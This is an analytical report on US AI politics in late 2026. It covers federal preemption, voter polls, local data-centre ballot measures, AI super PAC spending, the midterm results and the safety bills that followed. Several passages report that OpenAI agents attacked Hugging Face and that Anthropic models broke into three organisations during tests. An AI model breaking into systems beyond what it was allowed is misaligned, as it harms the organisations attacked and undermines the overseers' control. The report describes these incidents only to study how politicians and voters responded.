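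Fiefia accepts a similar division. At a debate on 1 December, he said states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He still plans to reintroduce his own bill on safety plans and incident reports because Congress has passed nothing to replace it.

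In December 2026, no federal statute blocked state AI laws. Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under Trahan's version, New York and California could keep any stricter rules they had, so companies would still face different requirements from state to state, which the moratorium's supporters had wanted to prevent.

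## AI agent incidents, polls and the 2026 midterm elections

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into company networks, people who build AI warned of catastrophe, polls found most voters worried, and Americans elected a new Congress. If the loop critics describe works, it should have produced a federal law on AI safety in these months, but Congress did not pass one. Governors and local voters did act, but mainly against data centres, which public opinion had turned against before the summer's first incident.

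| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a letter about the pace of AI development |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins by its own models |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" |
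| 15 September | Two senators press for a vote on their AI bill |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September – 5 October | Reuters and Ipsos poll voters on AI |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 9 November | The Senate advances an energy bill that covers data centres |

### Incidents, warnings and the response in Congress

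Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026.

In their letter, the employees asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, all far more senior than Coxon. Yet politicians reacted more visibly to Coxon. Within about 48 hours of his post, Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell".

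Over the following week, members of Congress started several bipartisan efforts (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The warnings also revived older proposals, including a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems.

This timing suggests that publicity itself had an effect, because the attack on Hugging Face was by then almost two months old. But OpenAI published its full account only in late August, so some politicians may have been reacting to that. The incidents may also have made politicians more willing to believe Coxon.

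Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, gave the incidents as their reason for seeking a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. It is unclear from the letter whether they would have sent it without the previous week's headlines.

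Nobody can separate the attack's effect on public opinion from the effect of the coverage, because almost everyone outside the companies involved learned what the agents did from the news, directly or secondhand. Researchers could compare two similar incidents that received very different amounts of coverage, but they would need surveys from before and after each one. The combined effect was also small on the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control, where the share of worried voters hardly changed from the previous year.

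The alarm did not overcome opposition from the leaders of the House and the White House. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026) judged three days later, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to legislate before the midterms had essentially gone.

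### How voters rated the government

Most voters thought the government was doing too little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress, according to CNA. A third of Republicans shared this view of the administration. Most Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) supported stricter government regulation.

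The interviews began the day after the White House accord, which evidently did not satisfy most voters. Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that demand for regulation falls after the government acts, but the poll can't test this because the pollsters did not report earlier results for the same question. Many respondents may not have heard of the accord, or may have thought voluntary promises did not count as action.

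In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though some of them probably disapproved of him in general. The Democrats did not benefit much. About four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split between the parties, the Los Angeles Times reports. Only about half of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with AI.

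These results showed that voters were unhappy, but not that either party would gain votes by promising a particular law. About as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control, and a legislator could address one concern without addressing the other.

### A federal promise, state laws and local limits

The accord asked AI companies to have internal and external auditors check the safety of their systems, but stated no consequences for a company that failed to comply. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left room for later regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures, and that Trump had encouraged the industry to police itself.

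State law is stronger than the accord on some of the same matters. A company could ignore the accord's auditors without breaking the law, because the accord is only a promise. But a developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law in California under SB 53, and will in New York once the RAISE Act takes effect. Both state laws predate the summer's incidents, so they weren't a response to them.

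Governors and towns instead used their power to decide what companies could build. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had welcomed data centres, but over the summer both moved to pause or restrict them.

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Other trackers give slightly different totals. The election website Ballotpedia counted 47 decided measures in the whole of 2026, 46 of which favoured tighter limits (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

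Many of these measures were milder than the headlines about "bans" suggested. In the Midwest, the most common type capped a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts. A moratorium in Maine lasted 180 days. One Kansas measure went much further, imposing a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

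Across the measures, 77% of voters favoured restrictions, but *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, puts the total at only 265,967 votes. Places with an unpopular project were also the most likely to hold a vote, so the towns were not a random sample of the country. National surveys are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is.

It is unclear how much construction such limits have prevented. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Lichtenberg cites the tracker Data Center Watch, which found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. The figures may differ partly because Data Center Watch counts any kind of opposition,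 including protests that persuade a developer to leave before a council votes.

### Why officials acted faster on data centres

The size of the poll majorities does not explain why officials acted on data centres before AI's risk to humanity. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, more voters thought AI could endanger humankind (62%) than wanted limits on building data centres (56%). Only 43% of Republicans supported such limits.

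One difference is that people can see a data centre. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the buildings as one of the few tangible signs of AI development. Families living beside one may also hear its cooling equipment every night. There is no similar sign that a future AI system will escape human control, and politicians who warn of it have to rely on experts who disagree with one another.

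Household costs also gave campaigners a simple argument. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. But costs may matter less than his account suggests. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), people who opposed data centres explained why in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%.

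Lichtenberg reports that a Reuters/Ipsos survey that asked directly about electricity prices found 77% of respondents worried that data centres would raise them. The two results are compatible, because people can worry about a cost when a pollster asks about it but not name it as their main reason.

Local veto powers probably made the biggest difference. A council can refuse permission for a building, and a governor can stop issuing permits. In some places residents can put the question on the ballot themselves, and citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the November measures. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, chose to restrict data centres there, but they could not vote on whether a laboratory in California should train a more powerful model.

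A federal safety law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. Opponents can stop it at any of those stages. A data centre developer, by contrast, needs permission to build, so a single council can block a project in its area by refusing.

Some campaigners think people oppose data centres because they fear AI itself. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent voters' anxiety about losing their jobs to AI and about energy prices. But in the August survey, only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry when explaining their opposition. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose a local data centre, which gives Steinhauser some support. The influence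 could run in either direction, though, because a noisy building site might turn someone against AI.

If people are really protesting against AI, local limits on data centers are a poor remedy. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* think projects may move to other states, where a company could train the same model with the same risk of losing control of it. Critics who fear that alarm produces badly designed rules have a fair argument here, although the limits do work for a town that objects to noise or water use.

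The effects of news coverage and direct experience on public opinion are easier to separate for data centres than for rogue agents, since some people live near a data centre and others don't. The available evidence suggests that living nearby doesn't fully explain opposition to data centres. CBS News found majority opposition in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University told FOX 2 Detroit that views differed little across Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming communities (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

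Most of these people can't live next to a data centre, so many must have learned of the problems from the news, campaigners or friends. But higher electricity prices also affect people many miles from a site, who see their bills even if they have read nothing about AI. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to compare similar towns with and without a proposed data centre, and record each person's electricity costs and news consumption.

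### Money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily to support or oppose candidates based on their positions on AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two former members of Congress founded Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and draws much of its support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

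An associated nonprofit, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of this on condition that the nonprofit did not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave Public First's super PACs $1 million.

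NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two networks' records shortly after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

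Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

The largest fight over AI policy was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money helped one advocate of regulation defeat another.

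The defeat might still discourage other politicians from making AI regulation their main cause, but Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI later withdrew a planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after his own employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

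Both networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, Sledge found. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, another reason for Leading the Future was that it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and influence their views.

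Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any close race in November. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First, which favours regulation, also supported several Republicans who lost, so a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network supported them.

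A donation also doesn't guarantee that a politician will agree with the donor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation. Some of the group's adverts did not discuss AI. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one for a Texas candidate mentioned only "promoting American technology investment" and the race with China. Voters who liked that advert did not necessarily support the group's position on regulation.

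### Whether AI changed the election result

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and 33% called them a major one. The exit poll is much stronger evidence that the issue matters to voters than the usual poll about whether people want regulation.

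It still has two weaknesses. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter who cared only about her electricity bill would have counted alongside one who feared extinction. It also did not require people to rank AI against other issues. Nazzaro and Frazin report that CBS News found data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

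Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25% for a Republican. Much of that gap would exist even if the issue had influenced nobody, because 76% of Democrats opposed data centres, compared with 52% of Republicans. If there were equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and all voted for their own party, Democrats would get 59% of the votes of data centre opponents. In the survey, Democrats had the support of 66% of the opponents who had chosen one of the two parties.

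The researchers found that opposition to data centres was still associated with support for Democrats after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who had already decided to support a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centres. Respondents were interviewed only once, so the survey can't show whether this happened or whether the issue won their votes.

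Individual races are equally hard to interpret. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. In Texas, Abbott had already stopped issuing data-centre permits when he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a full moratorium. She said his was a pause "in name only". Voters may have distrusted his late change of position or wanted a Democrat for other reasons.

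Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 members elected to Congress after supporting a federal moratorium on data centres, including 17 who took seats from the other party. They did not report how many candidates with the same position lost. A fairer comparison would check whether candidates who opposed data centres did better than others from their own party in districts with similar voting histories.

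Politicians may act on the lesson they take from an election even if it is wrong. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the results an "early tremor" of a larger political change caused by AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money. These statements are better evidence of pressure on politicians than another poll showing majority support for regulation, though both men already favoured restraining the industry.

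### Congress after the election

In the first notable vote after the election, on 9 November, the Senate agreed 73–25 to advance a bill that would change how the federal government permits energy projects and protect customers from costs connected with data centres. Senators had introduced it in September, so the election did not prompt it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill still had to go through amendments and a final vote.

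Lawmakers also proposed many AI safety measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal agency to protect the public. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

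On 4 December, AP reported no clear consensus about which of these ideas could become law. Lawmakers still disagreed over preemption, among other things. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits of AI developers, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and states were passing laws.

Even a united Democratic Party could not pass such a law alone. With 56 senators, it would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, that would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

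Some of the resistance comes from competition between committees rather than objections to regulation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take work away from theirs.
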